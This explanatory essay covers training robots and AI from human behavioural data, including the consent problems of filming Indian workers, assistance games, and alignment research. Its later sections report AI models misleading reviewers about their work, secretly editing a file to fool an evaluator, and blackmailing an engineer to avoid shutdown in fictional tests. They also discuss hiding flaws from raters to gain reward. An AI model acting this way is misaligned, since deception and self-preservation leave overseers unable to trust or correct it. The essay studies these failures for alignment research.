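Recording people at work has become an industry. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes Memories.ai, a start-up that pays gig workers to film themselves preparing food, stocking shelves and repairing equipment. Its camera weighs less than 45 grams and is worn on the head, chest or wrist. The company says its contributors recorded more than a million hours in the first month of testing, nearly 50 times as much as EgoScale used. It aims to collect more than 10 million hours by March 2027, and says its customers include three of the five leading AI laboratories.

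Much of the filming takes place in India, where wages are low. In *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026), a 25-year-old in Chennai earns 250 rupees an hour, or less than $3, for doing housework with a camera on. At that rate, wages for EgoScale's footage would total about 5.2 million rupees, well under $100,000, and wages for 403,000 hours would total roughly $1 million, a small sum for a large technology company.

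Processing adds to the cost. At 30 frames a second, 20,854 hours of video contain about 2.25 billion frames, and software has to find the hands in each one. Memories.ai uses AI models to describe what happens at each moment, so customers can search for a particular action. Rick Zhuang, who works on Nvidia's models of the physical world, told Fortune that people still need to review the labels when hands make subtle movements or objects hide part of the view. Zhuang also said human video is most useful alongside robot demonstrations and simulation.

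### Consent and the fear of replacement

Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026) describes vendors who agreed to wear cameras for pay. The company told them it would use the footage to train robots, and several said they knew the robots might eventually do their kind of work.

Others found out only later what the cameras were recording or why. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a textile factory in southern India for $90 a month, had worn a camera three times before a reporter told her what it was for, according to NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026). In a garment factory near Delhi, managers told tailors that the cameras would show clients the quality of their work and lead to pay rises. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) reports that the tailors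 took out the memory cards and found that the cameras had recorded their conversations as well as their hands. A Guardian investigation, summarised in GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, found that factories were paid for the recordings and that many workers did not fully know how buyers would use them.

Even an informed worker may not be free to refuse when an employer hands out the cameras. Gig workers can more easily turn a job down, but their cameras may also film colleagues, relatives and passers-by who never agreed to be filmed. The Human Rights Research Center argues that gaps in India's privacy law make this industry hard to regulate. Robot developers could reduce some of the harm by, for instance, deleting the sound. They would probably lose little, since EgoScale's network learned from pictures, instructions and hand movements.

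A video of garment workers wearing cameras on their heads spread widely in April 2026. Arab News' *Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements* (2026) reports that India's oldest trade union objected to employers using workers to build tools for automating their own jobs. Workers interviewed for DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) also feared surveillance and a lack of legal protection.

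The workers' fear of being replaced is reasonable, though the timing is uncertain. Foxconn is already applying GR00T 2 to server manufacturing, and Nexuni is testing it on laundry. But Nvidia's results come mostly from experiments it chose itself, and Yi notes that neither GR00T 2 nor the general models have yet proved reliable over long periods in complex factories. A robot is also an expensive replacement for a worker who earns $90 a month, so workers in richer countries may be the first to lose their jobs to robots trained on recordings of Indian workers.

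## Learning by interacting with people

A network that learns from recordings depends on what the camera happened to film. In the kitchen example, the observer couldn't tell whether the office worker wanted coffee or tea until a colleague moved the coffee. A machine acting in the kitchen could move the coffee itself and see where she went, or ask her which she wanted. She could also help by choosing examples that show the machine what it hasn't yet learned.

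A machine can learn from much less data if it chooses its questions well. Suppose it has to find the most a customer would pay for a coffee, and every whole number of pence from 1 to 1,024 is equally likely. If it first asks whether she would pay more than 512 pence, either answer rules out half the amounts. Ten questions that each halve the remaining amounts leave only one. If the machine instead sees how she responds to ten random prices, about 170 amounts will still fit her responses on average. The saving depends on her answering consistently and on her true maximum being among the amounts the machine considers.

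### Examples picked to teach

A helpful teacher can save the learner some of this work. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, illustrate this with what is essentially the following game. A teacher thinks of an unbroken stretch of squares in a row of three, which gives six possibilities. The teacher marks two squares as inside or outside the stretch, and the learner guesses the stretch. Suppose it covers all three squares.

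| Squares marked as inside | Possibilities left | Chance that the learner guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Left and middle | 2 | 50 per cent |
| Left and right | 1 | 100 per cent |
| Middle and right | 2 | 50 per cent |

A random choice among these examples leaves 1.67 possibilities on average, and the learner guesses right two times in three. A teacher who marks the two ends leaves only the right answer.

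A learner can infer more from examples if it knows that the teacher is trying to help. Suppose the teacher marks the left square as inside and the right one as outside. The stretch could be the left square alone or the left and middle squares. But a teacher thinking of the left square alone could have removed all doubt by marking the middle square as outside instead of marking one of the other two. If teachers choose examples in proportion to how likely each is to produce the right guess, the longer stretch has a probability of 62.5 per cent instead of 50. The probability approaches 100 per cent if teacher and learner keep taking each other's reasoning into account.

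In a longer row the difference can be large. A row of 100 squares has 5,050 possible stretches. If a teacher marks squares 41 and 60 as inside, 1,681 stretches still fit, but a learner who knows that the teacher always marks the ends needs to consider only one.

People teach and learn roughly this way. Shafto and colleagues had students teach the position of a rectangle by marking two points. After adjusting for area, 87 per cent of the points they put inside the rectangle were in its corners. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with those points near the corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not.

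Demonstrations also change when people want to teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had people cross a grid where stepping on some colours of tile lost them points. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those who knew someone else would learn from their moves walked over several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. A standard method of inverse reinforcement learning recovered the rewards better from the teaching demonstrations, even though it assumed people were only doing the task. A robot might therefore learn more from an hour of deliberate teaching than from an hour of people just doing their jobs, which is what most recordings of adults at work show.

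Trusting a teacher has risks too. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) describe teaching as creating an inductive bias "for better and for worse", because children learn the lesson quickly but consider fewer alternatives. Not all instruction has this effect. In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, preschoolers played with a toy that did four things. Instruction with a demonstration of one reduced their discovery of the other three, but instruction without a demonstration did not. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) points out that a teacher's mistakes are another danger. If the teacher in the long row marks square 42 by accident, a learner who expects the teacher to mark the ends will certainly get the wrong answer, while a more cautious learner will still consider the right one possible.

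### Learning games from play and advice

Colas and colleagues tested their learners, which combine experience with advice, on ten simple video games made of coloured squares. Players had to discover what each colour did and how to win, and had 15 lives to complete four levels. In one game, players pushed objects together to make new ones, and in another they protected allies.

The artificial player keeps 20 candidate sets of rules, each written as a small program that it can run. It judges a set of rules T by its experience E and the advice L:

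P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

The prior, P(T), favours sets with fewer rules. To estimate P(E | T), the player repeats its past actions in a simulation of the candidate rules and counts how often the same events happen. To estimate P(L | T), it applies inverse planning to language. It gives the candidate rules to a language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and calculates how likely the model is to write the exact advice the player received.

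Suppose a player thinks yellow is equally likely to be deadly or harmless, then receives the advice "avoid yellow". If the language model would write those words one time in a million when yellow is deadly and one time in a hundred million when it is harmless, the probability that yellow is deadly rises to 99 per cent. Only the ratio of those two rates affects the result, so the language model doesn't have to predict people's exact words well.

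The player also chooses what to try next. It scores each possible action, such as touching a green square, on how much it would help win the game and on how much the 20 candidates disagree about the result. It can therefore look for situations that distinguish between rival explanations, which a network trained on recordings can't do.

Colas and colleagues compared this artificial player with 120 people, who each played five games. A third had no advice, a third had advice from an earlier human player, and a third had advice from the artificial player. Without advice, the median person solved the game within ten lives in nine of the ten games, and the artificial player did so in all ten. It did better than people at a game that needed quick planning. In the game about combining objects, about a quarter of people experimented as systematically as it did, but 40 per cent failed to complete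 even two levels.

Advice from people reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for human players and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the artificial player. The table shows the improvement in score over playing without advice. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how many levels a player completes and how quickly.

| Who wrote the advice | Gain for people | Gain for the artificial player |
|---|---|---|
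| People | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| The artificial player | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Machines and people could teach each other. The artificial player learned more from other artificial players' advice than from people's, probably because people included encouragement and analogies, such as "orange is like terminator", that it couldn't use. People did about equally well with advice from either source. Warnings reduced deaths by 37 to 67 per cent in four of the games, but advice helped people little in games that depend on fast reactions.

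About 11 per cent of people's messages contained mistakes. In one game, a person and an artificial player were wrongly warned about green squares and avoided them for the first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times. Bonawitz and colleagues found the same risk in teaching children.

In another experiment, each artificial player had only two lives before it passed its advice to the next. Over ten generations, performance improved in every game that the first player hadn't already mastered, although later players sometimes did worse in two of the games. One reason is that a message might describe only one of two good strategies and discourage the next player from looking for the other.

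These learners need few examples mostly because of what Colas and colleagues built into them. The candidate rules were written in the same programming language as the games, and the model of how people give advice came from text. Learning one game also didn't help the artificial player learn another faster. A language model playing by itself never completed more than one level of any game, but it was the same Llama model, and much newer systems do far better on unfamiliar games.

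### When to watch someone and when to explore

Watching other people takes time, and they may not want what you want. If a friend sets off down the street at lunchtime, following her is a good way to find a restaurant only if she is hungry and knows a good one. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested whether people take these factors into account.

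In their game, the participant has to reach a particular treasure chest. A coloured barrier may block the way, and only one of the wizards of that colour has the amulet that opens it. A computer-controlled player knows which wizard has the amulet but may be trying to reach a different chest. At each step, the participant can either watch the other player move, for a small penalty, or make their own move, for a larger one.

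The model of a rational player compares how many points the player can expect to lose by exploring right away and by watching the other player first. Suppose that visiting the wrong wizard first loses 20 points, and there is an even chance of doing so. Guessing then loses 10 points on average. If the other player is sure to need the same amulet, and watching long enough to see which wizard they are heading for loses 3 points, it is better to watch. But if there is only a one in four chance that the other player needs the same amulet, watching saves 2.5 points on average and loses 3, so it is better to explore.

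Simply copying another player works well when that player knows more and wants the same thing, but when the goals may differ, it works better to infer what the other player wants and knows. A player who can do this can often stop watching once the other turns towards one wizard or is clearly going somewhere irrelevant. On one map, people watched for about 6 steps and the model for 5, while versions that couldn't infer goals watched for 9.

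Across 54 versions of the game, the model's predictions of how long people would watch had a correlation of 0.83 with how long they watched. The 206 people in the analysis spent an average of 77.4 points per game, compared with 76.7 for the model. The average was 83.7 for a version of the model that assumed the other player always had the same goal, and 86.0 for one that always watched until the other player reached a wizard or stopped. People seem to combine both kinds of reasoning, at least when the rules are this clear. But participants knew that the other player was an expert, so the experiment didn't test whether they could recognise someone with a false belief and avoid copying them.

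Skill at learning from others may come partly from experience. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,941 people, which found that people changed how they learned from others according to the rewards it had brought them. A machine could acquire this kind of bias by interacting with people, without anyone programming it in.

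### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to get what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed this as an alternative to having a machine passively watch an expert. A robot that sees someone make coffee should help her get coffee, rather than try to get coffee for itself, and it may need to ask her what a button does. Because they succeed or fail together, both do better when she teaches the robot and it learns from her.

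In the main example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51, and that the robot expects her to make whatever is immediately worth most to her.

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot infers | The robot makes | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
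| Two staples | 1.02 | She prefers staples, perhaps strongly | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | She likes both equally | 50 of each | 50.0 |

She gives up 0.02 in the first round to gain 4.1 in the second. So an expert who acts as if nobody were watching is not always the best teacher, even for a robot designed to learn from such experts.

A robot that never expects people to teach can also get stuck. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. For shape A, the person's next block has to go on the side. For shape B, it can go on the side or on top. If the robot initially gives A a probability of b, and the person puts a block on the side, the robot's new probability for A is

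b / (b + (1 − b) / 2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.25, this is only 0.4, so the robot finishes shape B. A block on top wouldn't help either, so the person can't get shape A. A robot that expects teaching would conclude from a block on the side that she wants A, because if she wanted B she would have put the block on top to make that clear. But some people don't think about what their actions reveal. If one of them wanted B and put a block on the side, this robot would wrongly conclude that she wanted A.

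Solving assistance games exactly is hard because the machine has to plan for every goal the person might have and everything it might learn. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor, and found that in the solutions to larger games the human player taught the machine. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, found efficient methods for repeated games that approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible result. They also proved that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable in the worst case, though particular tasks may be much easier.

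### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled assistance games from a handful of possible goals to more than 10^400. In their version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Each block that either of them correctly places or removes earns a point, and each mistake loses one.

A standard trial-and-error learning method failed because the assistant had to learn what the person wanted and how to help at the same time, from a score that also depended on the person's moves. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two problems by extending AlphaZero, a system that mastered chess and Go.

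1. A neural network reads everything that has happened so far. It predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It also suggests moves for the assistant and estimates the future score.
2. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate many sequences of moves and picks a promising one.
3. After a batch of play, training adjusts the network to match the real plans, the person's real moves, the final scores and the moves that the search preferred.
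4. The improved network plays again, and the process repeats.

Learning by interacting with people takes far more practice than real people could provide, so Laidlaw and colleagues had to simulate the person. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, with an expert human assistant in half of the sessions, and compared several kinds of simulated builder.

| Builder | Error in predicting people's moves | House completed after 10 minutes |
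|---|---|---|
| Planner trained only for reward | 6.85 | 100 per cent |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41 per cent |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75 per cent |
| Real people | None | 80 per cent |

The planner was too good, and the imitator's small mistakes accumulated. The combination predicted people nearly as well and worked at about their speed. This fits Lake and colleagues' finding that a modest amount of human data can work well when it corrects a model that already assumes something about how people think.

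On new houses, an assistant trained with this combined builder did 26 per cent of the work and cut the simulated person's building actions from 245 to 179. Laidlaw and colleagues trained another assistant to predict builders' moves and then imitate the human expert, much as companies train chatbots before using people's ratings. This second assistant did 3 per cent of the work.

Sixteen real people then tested the assistants. Each built the same house alone and with three different assistants. People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones.

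This is good evidence that a machine can learn to infer people's goals from their actions and help them accordingly. The comparison with imitation is less convincing, because the imitator had only about nine sessions of expert help to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise indefinitely with a simulated person. AssistanceZero was tested on new houses, but the task was the same one it had trained on. Nobody has tested whether such an assistant would learn a different kind of task faster.

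### Scarce time and simulated partners

Human time is a bigger problem for interaction than for recording. A company can use the same video to train many networks, but a conversation with one version of a machine doesn't show how the person would have responded to the next version. To prepare the imitator, Laidlaw and colleagues generated 10,000 simulated building sessions. Real people would have needed more than 3,300 hours to complete that many sessions at 20 minutes each. Using services where people already spend their time may help. *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (Krishna, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that learned about pictures by interacting with hundreds of thousands of people on a photo-sharing network.

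People also adapt to machines. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to change their demonstrations to help the machine learn faster, so a model of how people behave may become less accurate once they start using the machine. Their theory assumes that both players can agree on the best pair of strategies beforehand, which they accept is unrealistic. In the Minecraft study, each person built only one house with each assistant, so there was little time for the benefits or problems of adapting to appear.

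Training with simulated partners takes less of people's time, but the partners pass on whatever their designers got wrong about people. When Laidlaw and colleagues paired assistants with other simulated builders, those trained with purely reward-driven builders did worst. The BabyLM models that learned from feedback also got it from a simulated partner, a larger language model, rather than a parent. People are still needed to check these partners. Eighteen recorded sessions were enough to build a useful partner for a single task in Minecraft, but it is unclear how many would be needed for an assistant that helps with anything people do.

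## What human-like biases would do for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, including in situations nobody trained them for. An assistant that misreads a house plan in Minecraft wastes a few blocks, but the same kind of mistake matters much more when an AI system handles a company's email or writes its software.

Part of the difficulty of alignment is that any set of examples of good conduct fits many rules. An assistant that gave honest answers throughout its training may have learned to be honest, or to say what reviewers approve of. The hope is that a learner with human-like inductive biases would pick the rule people had in mind.

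### How much of this researchers have tested

There is good evidence that a bias a network has already acquired can determine which value it learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on different documents. Both sets explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one attributed them to a liking for affordable things and the other to a liking for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

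These two biases were not especially human, though. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether it helps a learner to judge similarity as people do. In the simplest version of their method, the learner predicts an action's score by multiplying the known score of another action by the similarity between the two.

Suppose someone gives a household robot a reward of −10 for stealing sweets. If the robot treats stealing a bicycle as 0.8 similar to this and buying sweets as 0.1 similar, it predicts rewards of −8 for stealing the bicycle and −1 for buying sweets. A robot that grouped actions by the objects involved might reverse these similarities, and would then avoid buying sweets but steal the bicycle.

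In the experiment, people rated the morality of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, from 0 to 100. About twenty language models each supplied a set of similarities between the actions for a simple learner to use. The learner had 1,000 turns to find out how people rated 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without feedback. Learners with more human-like similarities chose higher-rated actions in both stages, and chose fewer immoral ones while learning. The pattern also held for other values, including honesty and fairness. When the researchers instead rewarded the learner for choosing actions with long descriptions, human-like similarities no longer worked best.

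This is the most direct test of the hope so far, but it compares existing language models, and the more human-like ones may simply have been better models. Wynn and colleagues also ran simulations in which deliberately corrupting the similarities made performance worse. But they had calculated the uncorrupted similarities from the moral scores themselves, so those similarities contained the answer. The language models had also learned their similarities mostly from text, so the result is weak evidence about behavioural data.

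Making a model slightly more human-like may not help. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) reports a U-shaped relationship in vision models, where those moderately aligned with human representations learned worse from few examples than those with high or low alignment.

Nobody has shown that biases learned from behavioural data would lead a capable AI system to pick the intended rule when the stakes are high. *Brain-inspired LLM alignment* suggests that simple inborn rewards may steer most people well only because human learning evolved alongside them. If so, the same rewards could give a machine with different biases quite different values. This is an argument for wanting human-like biases, but it doesn't show how to copy them.

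### Learning the prior

In 2020, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a method called learning the prior, which would use human judgement in place of a network's own biases. Suppose a government has a record of billions of past forecasting questions and their answers, and wants predictions about the coming years. A network trained on the record would extrapolate from it according to its own biases. A person who had absorbed the whole record might do this more sensibly, but nobody can read that much. The method is meant to estimate what such a person would predict.

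1. A search proposes a set of background assumptions, Z. This might be a few pages of facts, estimates and rules for extending trends.
2. People judge how plausible Z is in itself.
3. People also answer individual questions, old and new, as if Z were true. A network learns to imitate these answers, so that people don't have to answer every question.
4. The search looks for the Z with the highest score:

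score = ln P(Z) + sum of ln P(answer | question, Z) over the whole record

5. The network answers the new questions as people would if they accepted the winning Z.

The first term is people's judgement of the assumptions, and the second measures how well those assumptions fit the data. When two sets of assumptions fit equally well, as with the apples and pears, people's judgement decides between them. When one set fits better, the data can easily outweigh that judgement. Suppose one set gives the right answers a typical probability of 71 per cent and another gives them 70 per cent. After 1,000 questions, the first set wins unless people found the second about 1.4 million times more plausible.

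The network only has to imitate people on the kinds of question it was trained on, while generalising from past to future relies on human judgement. Christiano saw two main difficulties. Searching for a good set of notes, Z, may be much harder than training a network directly. The predictions would also be only as good as those of someone who had read a few pages of notes, and so worse than those of someone with years of experience with the data.

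To get beyond this level, people could let Z grow too large for anyone to read. They would then judge it with the help of AI assistants, or by listening to two AI models debate what it implies and cite short passages from it. The method would then depend on these other techniques, which may not work.

Rare failures are a further problem. Suppose a network is trained on 100,000 questions and then answers a million more, and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous. The network has a 90 per cent chance of giving no disastrous answers during training, and a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano accepted that the method guarantees only good average performance and would need a separate defence against such failures.

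Christiano later moved away from having a second network write out an enormous Z. He came to think that Z would have to be about as large as the prediction network and reflect its structure, so people would have to understand something nearly as complicated as the network itself. In 2021, he turned with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu to the related problem of getting a network to report what it knows. Learning the prior remains a clear account of what it would mean to borrow human biases, but nobody seems to have demonstrated it on a large dataset. It also relies on people's considered judgements rather than recordings of their behaviour.

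### What the evaluator believed

Companies train AI models partly on people's ratings, and a rating depends on what the evaluator thinks the model did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which a simulated robot hand was learning to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

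AI reviewers make similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems whose write-ups convinced reviewers that the systems had done work they hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that type of cheating.

Lang and Forré propose attributing each rating to what the evaluator believed had happened. They assume that people judge an outcome by its features, and that a rating is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. For example, if an evaluator rates two computer programs and the machine has access to her beliefs about each, it would attribute each rating to the features she believed that program had.

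| Program | What is true | What she believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It works but has a hidden security flaw | It works and is secure | 1 |
| B | It works but has an obvious security flaw | It works but has a flaw | −4 |

She rated A at 1, so a working program is worth 1 to her. She rated B, a working program with a flaw, at −4, so the flaw is worth −5. The machine can conclude that A is really worth −4 to her, although she gave it 1.

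If she had rated only A, any value for a flaw would fit her feedback, +5 as well as −5. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the true objective can be recovered if the real features of every possible outcome can be written as a weighted sum of the features she believed were present in the cases she rated. In this example, the real features of A are the same as the features she believed B had. An evaluator can therefore misjudge some cases without ruining the inference, as long as she judges enough others correctly.

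The hard part is knowing what she believes. Without that, a rating of 1 for program A could mean that she missed the flaw or that she doesn't mind flaws, the same ambiguity as in the office worker's walk. Lang and Forré show that a more flexible model of her beliefs can replace the exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can and still leaves only one possible objective. But more flexible models tend to leave more objectives possible. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this.

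Behavioural data could be especially useful here, because a record of which lines of code the evaluator read, and for how long, is evidence about whether she noticed the flaw. A network that inferred beliefs well from such records could supply what the theory needs, but so far the networks that learned by watching simulated agents have been poor at detecting false beliefs.

### Shaping generalisation with text

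Text is the main alternative to behavioural data as a source of better biases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied why Claude, Anthropic's AI model, misbehaved in some fictional tests. In one, Claude discovers that it is about to be shut down and can blackmail an engineer to prevent it. The researchers concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so in unfamiliar situations it fell back on expectations about AIs that it had learned from internet text, probably including science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

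They gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, several kinds of further training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | 30 million | 3 |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1 |
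| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1 |

The advice came from conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and Claude had nothing at stake. The model trained on it did best in a separate audit of misbehaviour, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but not behaviour in such audits. Misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why.

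In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits lasted through later training with rewards. Li and colleagues got similar results with the open model Qwen2.5-32B, whose misbehaviour fell from 68 to 5 per cent after it trained on documents explaining the intended principles and then on examples of good conduct. Training on examples with written reasoning but without the documents reduced it only to 48 per cent. With a newer Qwen model and far more of these examples, the documents made little difference, as one would expect if they act as a prior.

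Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well. This helped on questions resembling the documents but made no clear difference in realistic tests of the model as an agent. In ordinary conversations, documents about AIs that choose badly helped about as much as those about AIs that choose well. These results may be compatible with the more encouraging ones, because OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and Li and colleagues also found that documents alone did much less than documents followed by examples.

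Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner report fixes for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, that carried over to new tests and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Text can shape how a model generalises, but developers can't yet predict how broadly the effect will apply. Other kinds of data might therefore help, although nobody has compared behavioural data with an equal amount of text explaining the same principles.

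### Copying prejudice and error

Human data contain prejudices as well as useful biases. Wynn and colleagues cite studies that found widespread racial and gender biases in language models and traced them to the training data. They add that many corrections are superficial, so the biases return in longer interactions. Models can also learn human mistakes, as Lake and colleagues' network did when it learned to copy people's errors in following instructions.

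Developers could choose to copy only some human biases. Judgements about which pictures look alike probably contain less prejudice than records of whom employers hired. In learning the prior, people could also read the assumptions in Z and reject prejudiced ones, at least while Z is short. But to sort good biases from bad ones, developers would have to separate people's goals from their errors, and they can't do that from behaviour alone. The choice of people matters too. The raters in Wynn and colleagues' study were all English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the workers whom companies film for robot training are another narrow group.

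Human-like generalisation may also be undesirable in some situations. People who are about to lose their jobs sometimes lie or make threats. A machine that generalises from its training like a typical person might do the same in a similar situation, and developers want it to behave better.

### Predicting values without adopting them

A system can know what people value and still pursue something else. After Kutasov and colleagues trained models on the constitution, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. A gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. The theory-of-mind tests showed a similar gap between knowing what a character believed and using that knowledge.

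Some evidence connects a model's knowledge to its conduct. Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to behave better in the blackmail test. Li and colleagues' cheese experiment shows that explanations can change what a model prefers in new situations, as well as what it can describe.

A harder case is an assistant that could have learned either to be honest or to say what reviewers approve of. A learner with human concepts understands both rules, and both fit its training data wherever reviewers judge correctly. People sometimes tell their bosses what they want to hear, so it isn't obvious that a human-like bias would favour honesty. Developers would need examples where the two rules lead to different answers, or a prior that favours honesty more strongly than one learned from people's behaviour.

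### Exploiting what people believe

A system that can infer beliefs can also work out how to create false ones. In the programming example, a machine rewarded directly by the evaluator's ratings gains 5 points by hiding a flaw that she would otherwise notice. Lang and Forré cite an experiment in which a language model secretly changed a file to make a simulated evaluator think the model had completed a checklist. They also cite evidence that models can mislead people who lack the time or skill to check the models' work.

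Their method would remove the incentive if the model of the evaluator were accurate, since a flawed program would score −4 whether or not she noticed the flaw. But any error in that model would leave a way to cheat, which a capable system might find. Assistance games have the same weakness if the machine's model of the person is wrong.

Withholding behavioural data wouldn't prevent manipulation either, because language models already learn a lot about people's beliefs from text. But records of a particular person could show when she is tired, what she tends to overlook and whom she trusts, which general text can't. The risk therefore depends partly on who holds the records. A developer could use an evaluator's records to correct her ratings without giving the records to the system it is training.
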